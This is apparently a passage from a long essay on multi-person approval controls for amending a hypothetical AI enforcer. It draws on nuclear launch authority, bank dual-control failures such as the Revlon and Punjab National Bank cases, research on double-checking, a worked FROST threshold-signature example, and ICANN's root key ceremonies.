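Their stronger argument is about speed. A missile from Russia takes roughly 30 minutes to arrive, which leaves the president a few minutes to decide. Under a 2-of-2 rule, Knight-Boyle argues, the country might be unable to respond if the second official were dead, out of reach or unwilling to agree. An enemy who knew this might try to kill one of the two before attacking. A fallback could solve part of the problem. Three members of the Union of Concerned Scientists have proposed that the president need the consent of the next two people in the line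 of succession, but be able to act alone if nobody could reach them in a reasonable time. But a president who wanted to act alone could claim that they hadn't answered.

Most proposals avoid this difficulty by leaving retaliation to the president and restricting only first use. A bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025 would require congressional approval. Representative Scott Peters's bill of May 2025 would require the defence secretary to certify that the order was valid and legal. In a 2023 law review article, Jonas and McWhorter proposed requiring the president, the vice president and the defence secretary all to agree.

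The objection about speed is much weaker for first use, since a president considering a first strike usually has time to consult somebody. But the line between first use and retaliation can blur when an attack seems imminent, and arguing about it could take up the time that the exception was meant to save. Knight-Boyle also doubts that the Constitution allows anyone a veto over the commander-in-chief, and thinks sole authority may be the best arrangement available as long as the weapons exist. That conclusion seems too strong for first use, because a second approver would cover the case that people worry about most, a president who decides to attack without having been attacked. But Congress seems unlikely to act. Dumbacher reports in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that few members have signed on to such bills, although 61% of Americans are uncomfortable with sole authority.

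The vice president and the Speaker of the House would be better choices for second approver than the defence secretary, the usual suggestion, because the president can't dismiss either of them. The president picks the defence secretary and can dismiss one who refuses, so requiring the secretary's approval might in practice leave the decision to the president alone.

Other countries have met the same problem. Wellerstein reports that China is thought to require the heads of two committees to agree on nuclear use, but the same man heads both. Israel apparently requires the prime minister and the defence minister to agree. One person has often held both offices, and in that case another minister takes the second role. An AI enforcer would need a provision like Israel's, because over several decades one person or party could easily come to hold two of the keys.

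## Dual control in banks and the payments it failed to stop

Banks don't let the same employee enter and approve a payment. One person, often called the maker, enters the amount and the recipient. Another, the checker, must review and approve the entry before the software sends the money. A large payment may need a third person as well.

Bankers usually call splitting a payment into stages "dual control", but BankersOnline's *Defining Internal Controls* (2006) calls it "segregation of duties". It reserves "dual control" for cases where two people must act together to reach something, such as vault cash behind a key and a combination. The distinction matters because two people at a vault can watch each other, while a checker may see only what the maker entered on a screen.

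Mistakes can be expensive because large payments are hard to reverse. On Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers, each payment is immediate and final and can be as large as $999,999,999.99. *Wire Transfers* (2025), a guide for bank examiners published by the FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, lists the controls they should look for. A bank should separate three jobs: setting up employees' access, entering payments and approving them. Nobody who can send payments should have more than one set of login credentials. Examiners also look for limits on how much each employee can enter or approve, and for reconciliation (comparing the accounts with records from an independent source). The controls should cover back-up systems too. Examiners choose the procedures that suit each bank.

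Under the same guidance, administrators who create and delete users shouldn't be able to make payments. An administrator who could do both might invent a second employee and approve payments in that name. An AI enforcer would need the same separation, since whoever maintains its list of valid public keys could otherwise add enough false key-holders to reach a quorum.

### The Revlon payment

In August 2020 Citibank was collecting payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and passing them on to the lenders. It meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) recounts that the bank sent $900 million instead.

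Three people had approved the transfer, and the fullest account of their thinking is in the February 2021 ruling by the trial judge, Jesse Furman. Some lenders were leaving the loan, and Citibank's software had no easy way to settle with them, pay everyone's interest and keep the rest of the loan open. Staff therefore entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and tried to divert the principal to a "wash account", which would keep the money inside the bank.

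To divert the principal, the user had to tick three boxes, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal", and enter the wash account's number beside each. The maker, a contractor in India, filled in only "principal". The bank's manual required all three, but the mistake was easy to make because he wanted to divert only the principal. The checker, also a contractor in India, believed that filling in "principal" was enough. So did the final approver, a Citibank manager in Delaware, who replied that the principal was going to the wash account. All three looked at the screen expecting it to be set up correctly, and none of them noticed the error.

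The software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, with a prompt to continue, but it didn't show them the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning gave them no reason to stop. If it had shown $900 million, somebody would probably have noticed.

The threshold here was three out of three, but it gave very little protection because all the approvers saw the same misleading display and shared a wrong belief about how to read it. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have agreed with them. At Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, thieves caused a similar failure by tampering with what the signers saw.

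Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept a total of $504 million, according to Bloomberg's *Citigroup Wins Appeal in $500 Million Revlon Transfer Case* (2022). Furman ruled that they could keep it under discharge for value, a New York doctrine that lets a creditor keep money it is owed if it received the money without notice that the payment was a mistake. He thought the lenders had reasonably assumed that a bank like Citibank wouldn't send that much money by accident.

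The Second Circuit overturned his decision in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). It held that the warning signs should have led the lenders to ask questions, and that the loan wasn't yet due. Hill (2022) reports in *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* that the court called the earlier result a "huge windfall" for the lenders. Citibank settled with the ten lenders still in dispute that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

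Citibank could go to court, and it still took more than two years to clear up a mistake that everyone at the bank recognised within a day. If the key-holders of an AI enforcer approved an amendment that none of them had meant to make, there might be no court with power over the system, unless its designers had provided for one.

### Two approvals from one official

The approvers of the Revlon payment were honest, but investigators say an official at Punjab National Bank, a state-owned Indian bank, deliberately bypassed the second approval. In February 2018 the bank disclosed a fraud of about $1.8 billion at a branch in Mumbai. The branch had issued unauthorised letters of undertaking, in which one bank guarantees another bank's loan to a customer. The customers were jewellery companies linked to the diamond merchant Nirav Modi, and the lenders were mostly overseas branches of other Indian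 banks.

The guarantees went out over SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. The Indian news site Firstpost reported that each SWIFT entry was supposed to involve at least three officials: a maker, a checker and an authoriser. But the broadcaster Astro Awani reported on court documents from the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), India's federal investigators. According to those documents, Gokulnath Shetty, the branch's deputy manager, logged in with passwords that let him both send and review a message, and in at least some cases a more junior official could do the same.

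Reports differ on who else had the passwords. According to The Tribune, Shetty told investigators that he had illegally obtained a "level-5" password, which authorised guarantees, and had shared it with employees and directors of Modi's company. A source at the CBI told The Wire that Modi's staff logged in themselves and that bank officials took a commission on each guarantee. If that is right, the customer in effect approved its own credit. These are allegations and second-hand accounts of what suspects said in custody. The International Chamber of Commerce reported in 2019 that Shetty admitted issuing the first guarantees in 2010, and very many afterwards, but denied profiting from them. In every version, someone used a password to give the second approval, and no independent official read the guarantee.

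A separate check of the accounts might have exposed the fraud much sooner, but SWIFT wasn't linked to the bank's main accounting system, so the guarantees never showed up in the branch's books. In 2016, after incidents elsewhere, India's central bank repeatedly warned banks about misuse of SWIFT. According to a CBI charge sheet described by Firstpost, senior executives at Punjab National Bank took no meaningful action, and a general manager prepared a misleading reply to the central bank's questions.

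The FDIC's rule of one set of credentials per person is meant to prevent this sort of fraud, but it is hard to enforce by checking a list of users. If one official borrows another's password, the list still shows two people with one login each. Digital signatures have the same weakness, so one person with enough borrowed private keys could single-handedly approve an amendment to an enforcer.

### Fifteen zeros

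In April 2024 Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion when it meant to send $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'*, trace the error to the previous month, when a check for possible sanctions violations blocked four small payments to an escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared the payments, but they stayed stuck in its system. Its technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a back-up screen that staff rarely used. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but didn't.

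A second official, whose job was to check the transaction, approved it for processing the next morning. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment posted, and the bank reversed it several hours later. No money left Citigroup. The bank told Lake that it couldn't have executed a payment of that size. This is plausible, since the sum was more than 500 times the company's market value.

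The reason the second official missed the error isn't public. The clumsy screen may have made the number hard to read, but $81 trillion is so large that the official more likely approved the entry without really looking at it. People who approve payments all day learn that nearly all of them are fine, and approval can become a habit, as the checks at Minot did.

The maker and the checker both worked from the payment entry, but the third employee had the advantage of seeing what the payment had done to the balances. Reconciliation is meant to provide this separate view, and an AI enforcer could have an equivalent. Besides asking key-holders to read an amendment, its operators could run the amended system on old cases and have somebody who hadn't worked on the amendment look at which verdicts changed.

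Both of Citi's errors happened when staff were using an unusual procedure to work around the limits of their software. This is a bad sign for amendments, which would always be unfamiliar work. Key-holders who approve one every few years would be less likely than bank staff to approve out of habit, but more likely to misunderstand what the screen shows.

### Experiments on second checkers

Controlled experiments on bank approvers are hard to find, but researchers have tested second checkers in other work, with fairly discouraging results. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare. Two were about aviation, three were about chemical manufacturing, and four used proofreading and visual search tasks. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of the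 studies. The evidence is limited, because there were few studies and most were only of fair quality.

Hospitals have produced more research, because many require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them to a patient. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that the practice reduces errors. One of the better trials, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), had a more encouraging result. It assigned 43 pairs of nurses to single or double checks in a simulated case with deliberate errors. When the drug came in the wrong vial, 54% of the single checkers noticed, compared with all of the double-checking pairs. When the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, 9% of the single checkers noticed, and still only 33% of the double-checking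 pairs did. With so few pairs, the second difference could be chance.

Someone can catch a wrong vial by comparing two labels, but catching a wrong dose takes a calculation. Approving an amendment is much more like doing the calculation, and may be harder.

One reason for the poor results is that the second check is often not independent. Health System Sustainability, an Australian research centre, describes a study in which observers watched nurses give 5,140 doses, of which 3,563 required a double check. Two nurses usually took part, as the rule required, but only about 1% of those 3,563 doses received an independent check. In 92.5%, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second. The researchers found no significant link between double-checking and errors. In a hospital simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of only one of the seven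 double-check steps.

Double-checking seems to work better when the two people check independently. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes to find misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. People were also more accurate when matching information than when analysing it, the same pattern as with the vial and the dose.

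But a second person can also make the first one lazier. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated system alone or with a partner while doing other tasks. Those who had a partner and got no feedback on their own performance found 25% fewer failures, which eliminated the advantage of having two people. Individual feedback restored that advantage. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one person working alone catches 80% of errors. Two people who work equally hard and miss errors independently should together catch 1 − 0.2², or 96%. If each catches a quarter fewer, each catches 60%, and together they catch 1 − 0.4², or 84%, only slightly more than one person working alone.

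A second approver is worth having, but two signatures are poor evidence that two people examined what they signed. For an AI enforcer, it would help to have each key-holder study an amendment separately and record a judgement before seeing anyone else's, though this would take longer.

### The errors that nobody counts

A defender of dual control could fairly call these cases a biased sample, because newspapers don't report the payments that a checker sends back after spotting an extra zero. The cases show how dual control can fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does. Andrew Latham, a financial planner quoted by Lake, says that errors as large as the $81 trillion one are incredibly rare among the millions of transactions that major banks process each day.

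Better records of near misses would only partly solve this. Gandel and Franklin report that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 in 2023, counting cases where the bank processed the wrong amount but recovered the money. Former regulators and bank risk managers told them that near misses that large were unusual in the industry. But banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so comprehensive public figures don't exist. These errors had also already got past the approvers, so to calculate a failure rate, a bank would need to count the wrong payments its approvers stopped as well.

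A bank could get a reasonable estimate of how many errors its checkers miss by planting some, as the researchers did with the nurses. If it slipped 200 wrong payments into a test queue and the checkers approved 30, it would know that they missed about 15% of that kind of error under test conditions. The operators of an AI enforcer could plant faulty amendments in the same way. They would need the test more than a bank does, because real amendments would be too rare to show whether the key-holders were still reading them.

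## How threshold signatures work

When a bank's software counts approvals, it counts logins, so anyone who uses someone else's password or tampers with the software can get around the approval requirement. A threshold signature makes this harder because a quorum of key-holders must produce it together. They do so without assembling the whole private key, and a smaller group can't produce a valid signature even if it controls the software that collects the approvals.

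### Dividing a secret into shares

Threshold signatures build on a method for dividing secrets that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. His paper, *How to Share a Secret*, starts with a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, this takes 462 locks, because each group of five needs a lock that only the other six can open, and there are 462 ways to choose five people from eleven. Each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

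Shamir's scheme uses a curve instead of padlocks. Two points determine a straight line, and three points determine a parabola. If the secret is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, any three points on the parabola are enough to find it, but two are not.

Suppose the rule is 3-of-5 and the secret is 5. The person who divides the secret, called the dealer, picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and writes down the polynomial

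f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x²

All the arithmetic is modulo 17, so only the remainder after dividing by 17 counts. Each key-holder gets the value of f at a different x.

| Key-holder (x) | f(x) in ordinary arithmetic | Share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 19 | 2 |
| 3 | 32 | 15 |
| 4 | 49 | 15 |
| 5 | 70 | 2 |

To recover the secret, a quorum multiplies each share by a weight and adds up the results. The weight for key-holder i, written λᵢ, is the product of j/(j − i) over the other members j of the quorum. For key-holders 1, 2 and 3 the weights are 3, −3 and 1, which gives

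3 × 10 − 3 × 2 + 1 × 15 = 39

and 39 leaves a remainder of 5. Key-holders 3, 4 and 5 have different weights (10, −15 and 6). Their total is −63, which is also 5 modulo 17, because −63 + 68 = 5.

Now suppose only key-holders 1 and 2 cooperate. They can work out that the secret is 24 plus the third share, which they don't know. If it is 15 the secret is 5, if it is 16 the secret is 6, and so on through all 17 possibilities. The dealer chose the other coefficients at random, so every possibility is equally likely, and the two know no more about the secret than a stranger does, however much computing power they have. This is the strict form of split knowledge. A real scheme replaces 17 with a prime number that is typically more than 70 digits long.

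This method is vulnerable when the group uses the secret. Shamir suggested that a company could sign its cheques this way. Each executive would carry a magnetic card with one share, and a machine would rebuild the company's key from any three cards, sign the cheque and destroy the key. He noted that the machine stores no secrets between uses, so nobody needs to guard it against inspection. But it holds the entire key while signing, so someone who had tampered with it could keep a copy and sign alone from then on, and the later signatures would look normal. The dealer, who knew the secret from the start, could do the same. If an AI enforcer relied on this method, someone who had compromised the machine could copy the key during one properly approved amendment and permanently bypass the 3-of-5 rule.

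### An ordinary Schnorr signature

Threshold signatures avoid this by having each key-holder do part of the signing on their own device. This is easiest with Schnorr signatures, named after the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, because their main formula is a simple sum.

The scheme needs a mathematical group in which it is easy to raise a fixed element g to a power but infeasible to work back from the result to the power. Working back is known as the discrete logarithm problem. The powers of g repeat after q steps, where q is a large prime, so arithmetic on the exponents is modulo q. The private key is a random number s, and the public key is Y = g^s. To sign a message m, the signer picks another random number r, called a nonce, and computes

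R = g^r

c = H(R, Y, m)

z = r + c·s

Here H is a hash function, which turns any input into a number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The signature is the pair (R, z). Anyone with the public key can compute c and check that

g^z = R · Y^c

The two sides match because g^(r + c·s) equals g^r multiplied by (g^s)^c. The signature doesn't reveal s, because the random r masks it.

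The signer must never use the same nonce twice. Suppose q = 17, the private key s is 5, and the nonce r is 3. A message for which c = 6 gives z = 33, which is 16 modulo 17. If the signer uses r again on a message for which c = 2, then z = 13. Anyone who subtracts the second equation from the first gets 4s = 3 modulo 17, and the only solution is s = 5, the private key.

### FROST, step by step

Komlo and Goldberg (2020) showed in *FROST* how a group can produce a Schnorr signature efficiently. The steps below follow two later accounts, the full specification in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) and a shorter summary in *Dynamic-FROST* (Cimatti, De Sclavis and colleagues).

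The key-holders first generate a key without a dealer. Each key-holder i secretly picks a random polynomial fᵢ with t coefficients, where t is the threshold, and privately sends the value fᵢ(j) to each key-holder j. Everyone adds up the values they receive, including their own, to get their share, sⱼ. The group's private key s is the sum of the constant terms of all the polynomials, and nobody calculates it. In the example, the five key-holders might have picked the constants 3, 9, 16, 1 and 10, which add up to 39, or 5 modulo 17, but each of them knows only one of the five numbers. Each key-holder also publishes g raised to each of their coefficients, so that the others can check the values they received. Multiplying together the published values for the constant terms gives the public key, Y = g^s.

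A cheat could wait for everyone else to publish their values and then publish one that cancels theirs out, so that the group's public key matches a private key only the cheat knows. To prevent this, FROST makes each key-holder prove that they know the secret number behind the value they published. The cheat can calculate the cancelling value but doesn't know the secret number behind it, so they can't provide the proof. If anyone misbehaves, the group abandons the attempt to generate a key.

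The signing itself takes two rounds, which a coordinator usually organises.

In the first round, each member i of the quorum picks two secret nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends the coordinator the commitments Dᵢ = g^dᵢ and Eᵢ = g^eᵢ.

In the second round, the coordinator sends everyone the message m and the list B of all the commitments. Each signer's device computes

ρᵢ = H₁(i, m, B)

R = the product of Dᵢ · Eᵢ^ρᵢ over all the signers

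c = H₂(R, Y, m)

zᵢ = dᵢ + eᵢ·ρᵢ + λᵢ·sᵢ·c

H₁ and H₂ are hash functions, and λᵢ is the same weight as in Shamir's scheme. The binding factor ρᵢ ties each signer's contribution to this message and this list of commitments. Without it, an attacker who opened many signing sessions at once could combine contributions from different sessions into a signature on a message nobody had approved.

The number zᵢ is a partial signature. The coordinator adds up the partial signatures to get z and publishes (R, z). Because the weighted shares λᵢ·sᵢ add up to s, the total is z = r + c·s, where r is the sum of the terms dᵢ + eᵢ·ρᵢ. This is the formula for an ordinary Schnorr signature, so anyone can check it with the usual equation, g^z = R · Y^c.

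The shares from the worked example can produce a real, though useless, signature. The group consists of the powers of 8 modulo 103, which repeat after 17 steps, and the public key is 8⁵ = 14. The nonces and hash outputs are invented, with c = 6.

| Key-holder | Share sᵢ | Weight λᵢ | dᵢ | eᵢ | ρᵢ | Partial signature zᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
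| 3 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

The partial signatures add up to 16. The combined nonce is 3 modulo 17, so R = 8³ = 100 modulo 103, and the signature is (100, 16). It is valid because 8¹⁶ and 100 × 14⁶ both equal 13 modulo 103. A single signer with the private key 5 and the nonce 3 would have produced the same signature, but here no device ever held the private key.

Komlo and Goldberg proved that an attacker who controls fewer than t key-holders can't forge signatures, as long as the discrete logarithm problem is hard. This holds even if the coordinator is dishonest, because the coordinator never learns a share. It can still block signing, however, and it chooses which key-holders to ask. Key-holders who don't trust anyone to coordinate can send everything to each other instead.

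### Blocked sessions and reused nonces

Once a FROST session has started, every chosen signer has to finish it properly, and one bad partial signature spoils the result. The coordinator can find out who sent it, because each key-holder has a public value Yᵢ = g^sᵢ, and an honest partial signature satisfies

g^zᵢ = Dᵢ · Eᵢ^ρᵢ · Yᵢ^(c·λᵢ)

The coordinator can then restart without the culprit. A key-holder who doesn't reply is harder to deal with, and the specification leaves that problem to whoever builds the system. Cimatti and colleagues mention an add-on called ROAST, which ensures that signing eventually finishes if at least t key-holders cooperate.

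Nonces need more care, because each device has to keep them secret between the two rounds and then delete them. A device that crashed and restarted from a backup might reuse its nonces and expose its owner's share. *Arctic*, a later paper by Komlo and Goldberg, avoids storing nonces by having each device recompute them from its secret key. The drawback is that at least 2t − 1 key-holders have to take part. With seven key-holders and t = 3, five must sign, so three refusals would cause deadlock, compared with five under FROST. Three corrupt key-holders could still capture the system. Key-holders for an AI enforcer would rarely sign, so it would probably be better to use FROST and handle the nonces carefully.

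### Comparison with a multisig

In the older approach, called multisig, each key-holder has an ordinary key pair, and the system acts only after checking enough separate signatures. Bitcoin has long supported this. The table compares the two approaches for a 3-of-5 rule, using a common signature format with 64-byte signatures.

| | Multisig | FROST |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Each key-holder makes a key pair alone | All five generate a key jointly |
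| What the enforcer stores | Five public keys and the threshold | One public key |
| Signing | Each signs alone, at any time | The quorum signs together in two rounds |
| Size of the approval | 192 bytes | 64 bytes |
| What outsiders learn | The threshold and who signed | Neither |

A multisig approval gets larger and takes longer to check as the threshold rises, while a FROST signature's size and checking time stay the same. This matters on a blockchain, where many computers check and store every transaction and users pay for the space. *The Key to FROST*, from the Bitcoin software company Blockstream, lists lower transaction costs among FROST's advantages. The difference would hardly matter for an enforcer that might receive one amendment a year, since even with a threshold of 11, a multisig approval would take up only 704 bytes.

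A key-holder who signs a multisig amendment in March may have changed their mind by October, when a third signature arrives, but their signature is still valid. The amendment's text should therefore include an expiry date. A FROST partial signature is useful only within the session that produced it, so nobody can save it to combine with later ones. With either method, the text should also identify the version of the rules that it changes, or somebody could resubmit an old amendment after its repeal.

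FROST's privacy is useful in some cases. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, by Boneh and Komlo, gives the example of a company that divides its web server's key among several machines. If outsiders can't see the threshold, they don't know how many machines they would have to break into. But the paper also describes a bank where three of five executives approve a fraudulent transfer. The bank would want to know which three, and it can't learn that from a private threshold signature.

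In the worked example, the pair (100, 16) does not identify key-holders 1, 2 and 3 as the signers. Key-holders 3, 4 and 5 would have produced the same pair if they had signed the same message with nonces that also combined to 3.

Making the signers add their names to the message doesn't solve the problem. Boneh, Partap and Rotem point out in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* that a dishonest quorum could frame other people by signing a list of their names. The coordinator's records of partial signatures aren't reliable evidence against a corrupt quorum either, because three shares determine the whole polynomial. Key-holders 1, 2 and 3 could pool their shares, calculate that the other two shares are 15 and 2, and create partial signatures in the names of key-holders 4 and 5.

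With a multisig, key-holders sign with separate keys, so a quorum can't frame anybody whose key it doesn't have. More compact schemes have the same property. Recording which three of five people signed takes only four bits, so accountability needn't make signatures much longer. Boneh and Komlo propose a compromise in which the public can't tell who signed, but someone with a secret tracing key can. Several people could hold shares of that key, but an enforcer would then need rules for choosing those people as well, and they might be reluctant to expose their colleagues.

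Key-holders have more in common with legislators than with voters, since they exercise power over other people, and most legislatures record important votes by name. Whoever appoints key-holders also needs to know how they have used their keys before deciding whether to reappoint them. Secrecy would make it harder for a government to punish the key-holders who approved an amendment, just as the secret ballot protects voters. For an AI enforcer, a multisig or another accountable scheme therefore seems the better choice, unless the key-holders face a serious threat of retaliation.

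### Standards and quantum computers

Connolly and colleagues published a detailed specification of FROST through the research arm of the internet's standards organisation, but the document states that it "is not a standard". The specification doesn't fit the format of Bitcoin's public keys, so *BIP445* (siv2r, 2026) proposes a version that does.

NIST is further from a standard. Its call for threshold schemes is first meant to collect designs that experts can study before it makes recommendations. For the signature algorithms that NIST has already standardised, a jointly produced signature must pass the ordinary check, as a FROST signature does. Teams must first present a preview, then submit a specification, open-source code and test results for public analysis. NIST received 60 previews, including one for FROST in the first of three rounds, the last of which ended in October 2026. By late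 November it hadn't confirmed the deadlines for the full submissions, so official recommendations are probably some years away.

Many of the previews concern signatures that should resist quantum computers. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem and calculate a FROST private key from the public one, so an attacker wouldn't need any shares, however high the threshold. NIST has standardised quantum-resistant signatures for single signers, including one called ML-DSA. Three teams, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, have previewed ways for a group to produce ML-DSA signatures. Mithril and TALUS reported patents or patent applications that might cover their designs. Other teams are working on threshold versions of signatures built from hash functions.

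Schnorr signatures are easy to divide because partial signatures can be added together. Hash functions lack this property, since the hash of a sum isn't the sum of the hashes. A group that wants to hash a number none of its members knows therefore has to run a long joint calculation. Earlier work proved that a threshold version of one flexible family of quantum-resistant signatures must either use such calculations or have signatures that grow with the number of signers. *Threshold Signatures in the Head*, by Feneuil, Rivain and colleagues, presents a design whose signatures grow by as little as 200 bytes per signer, compared with about 2 kilobytes for an earlier approach. With eight signers, the whole signature takes 8.6 or 15 kilobytes, depending on the mathematical problem it relies on.

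That is over a hundred times the size of a FROST signature, but an enforcer could easily handle it. An enforcer also wouldn't have to wait for this research, because a multisig works with any signature algorithm. If five key-holders each have an ordinary ML-DSA key, the enforcer can require three ML-DSA signatures today.

### What a valid signature proves

Suppose an AI enforcer receives an amendment with a valid 3-of-5 threshold signature. If the key-holders generated the key jointly and the underlying mathematics still holds, somebody used at least three shares to sign that exact amendment. If a dealer created the key, even this is uncertain, because the dealer might have kept a copy of the key.

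One person can hold several shares, so a signature that needs three shares doesn't necessarily need three people. Shamir noted that a company could give its president three cards, each vice-president two and every other executive one. Any three executives could then sign a cheque, but so could the president alone, and the bank would see the same signature either way. That company would have chosen this arrangement, but an official who secretly borrowed two colleagues' devices would have the same power, as with the passwords at Punjab National Bank. A multisig has the same weakness, since it proves only that somebody used three different keys.

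A signature also doesn't show that the key-holders understood what they signed. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message before signing it. For a payment, this might mean checking that it is in the right form and that the organisation intended to make it. An amendment to an enforcer could be much harder to check. If the amendment retrains the AI system, the message might be a file containing billions of numbers, and the key-holders would probably sign a short hash of the file rather than the file itself. They could compare hashes to confirm that they all had the same file, but this wouldn't tell them how the retrained system would behave.

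A signature is still valid if the key-holder was forced to give it. A key-holder under threat might deliberately send a bad partial signature to make the session fail without openly refusing. In FROST, the coordinator's check would reveal who sent it.

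## The key ceremonies for the internet's root zone

A signature alone can't show who used the key, so the managers of the internet's master signing key use it in public ceremonies. Volunteers from outside the organisation watch and hold some of the physical keys.

### What the root key signs

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its top level is the root zone, a fairly short file that lists who runs .org, .uk and every other ending. Since 2010 the root zone has carried digital signatures, which form a chain. The root key signs a list of working keys, the working keys sign the root zone, the root zone authenticates the keys of .org, and so on down to individual sites. Resolvers, the computers that look up names for users, can store a copy of the public root key and reject any signed answer that doesn't trace back to it.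 Someone who could forge the root key's signature could approve a working key of their own and use it to sign false DNS records. If they also got those records to a resolver, perhaps by intercepting its traffic, the resolver would accept them and might send people who typed their bank's name to a thief's computer.

### A ceremony in El Segundo

ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, manages the root key through an affiliate. It keeps copies at sites in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Staff usually hold four signing ceremonies a year, according to *Root KSK Ceremonies*, published by IANA, the part of ICANN that administers the root.

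IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* documents the ceremony held in El Segundo on 11 February 2026, mainly to sign the working keys for April to June. Verisign, which maintains the root zone, makes those keys. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that Verisign sends ICANN a file containing the public keys for the next quarter a month or two before each ceremony.

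Each ceremony follows a written script, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets out what the script must contain. The ceremony administrator, a staff member, can enter the ceremony room only with another trained staff member, normally an internal witness, whose job is to watch. A cage off this room contains two safes, and a different employee opens each one. The first safe holds the hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that store the private key and never connect to a network. The second holds seven safe deposit boxes, one for each of the site's crypto officers, who are outside volunteers. Each box opens only with both the officer's key and a guard key that the administrator holds. The box contains the officer's credential, such as a smartcard, in a tamper-evident bag.

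At least three of the seven officers must take part. Staff insert the officers' credentials into the module one at a time, which activates it, and then load Verisign's file. To check that the file is genuine, either a Verisign representative known to the participants reads out its hash, or the software traces it back to the previous quarter's file. The module then signs nine sets of keys, one for each ten-day slot in the quarter. Each signature lasts 21 days so that the signatures overlap. Before anyone leaves, staff switch off the module, put everything in new sealed bags and lock it away.

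The February ceremony was scheduled from 10 a.m. to 3.30 p.m. with a break for lunch, but the signing software started all three of its logs within 13 minutes. Judging by the logs' names, one run continued a planned change of root key and the other two prepared a way to back out of it. Participants spent the rest of the day opening, checking and resealing items, and installing a backup module.

The public could watch all this live. IANA also invites people to observe in person, according to *Root KSK Ceremony 59*, though the room has space for only a few. Afterwards IANA published the annotated script, footage from three audit cameras, the logs, and a copy of the signing computer's operating system. External auditors also attend, and IANA's *DNSSEC Information* links to independent reports on how ICANN controls the key.

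### What the volunteers can do

A crypto officer goes home with an ordinary metal key, which does very little alone.

| Who | What they hold | What they can't do without others |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto officer (seven per site) | Key to the box containing their credential | Enter the site, open the safe, or open the box without the guard key |
| Recovery share holder (seven in all) | Card with one share of the key that decrypts the backups | Rebuild that key without four other holders, or reach the backups |
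| Ceremony administrator (ICANN) | Guard key to every box at the site | Enter the ceremony room alone, or open either safe |
| Safe controller (ICANN, two per safe) | Combination of one safe | Enter the safe room without the administrator and a witness |
| Verisign | The working keys | Bring a new working key into use without the root key's signature |

The recovery share holders are needed only if the modules fail. Each keeps a card in a safe-deposit box or somewhere similar, and any five of the seven can rebuild the key that decrypts the backups of the root key. The backups stay in ICANN's safes, and without them the share holders couldn't reconstruct the root key even if all seven conspired.

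The module stores the whole private root key, and the crypto officers hold credentials that only switch the module on, not shares of the key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) publishes the PIN for every officer's smartcard, which is 11223344. The PIN is no more secure than the eight zeros on the Minuteman panels, but here the designers rely on the safes and the boxes for security.

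Under the 2022 procedure, however, staff are to force a box open if its officer's key is unavailable, and they may force a safe if they have lost its combination. So an administrator, an internal witness and one controller for each safe, all working for the same organisation, could in principle reach a module, break into three boxes and sign whatever they liked. The cameras and alarms should record them, and the officers would find damaged locks and opened bags at the next ceremony. The volunteer officers therefore protect the key mainly by making misuse hard to hide. They also have some power to obstruct staff, because they aren't contractually bound to serve. If five of the seven at a site refused, staff could continue there only by an emergency procedure.

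In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an officer explains that officers check the seals and serial numbers and watch every step, while ICANN staff carry out the signing. If something unexpected happens, the procedure is that the administrator alone decides what to do, after consulting the internal witness.

The officers also have no say over the contents of the root zone. Verisign signs those with the working keys, so the officers play no part in deciding who runs a country's domain. If Verisign misused a working key, ICANN could refuse to sign the next one, but the signatures ICANN had already provided would stay valid until they expired. The three-of-seven rule therefore strongly protects the key at the top of the chain but does not protect against misuse of the keys just below it.

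### A stuck safe and a pandemic

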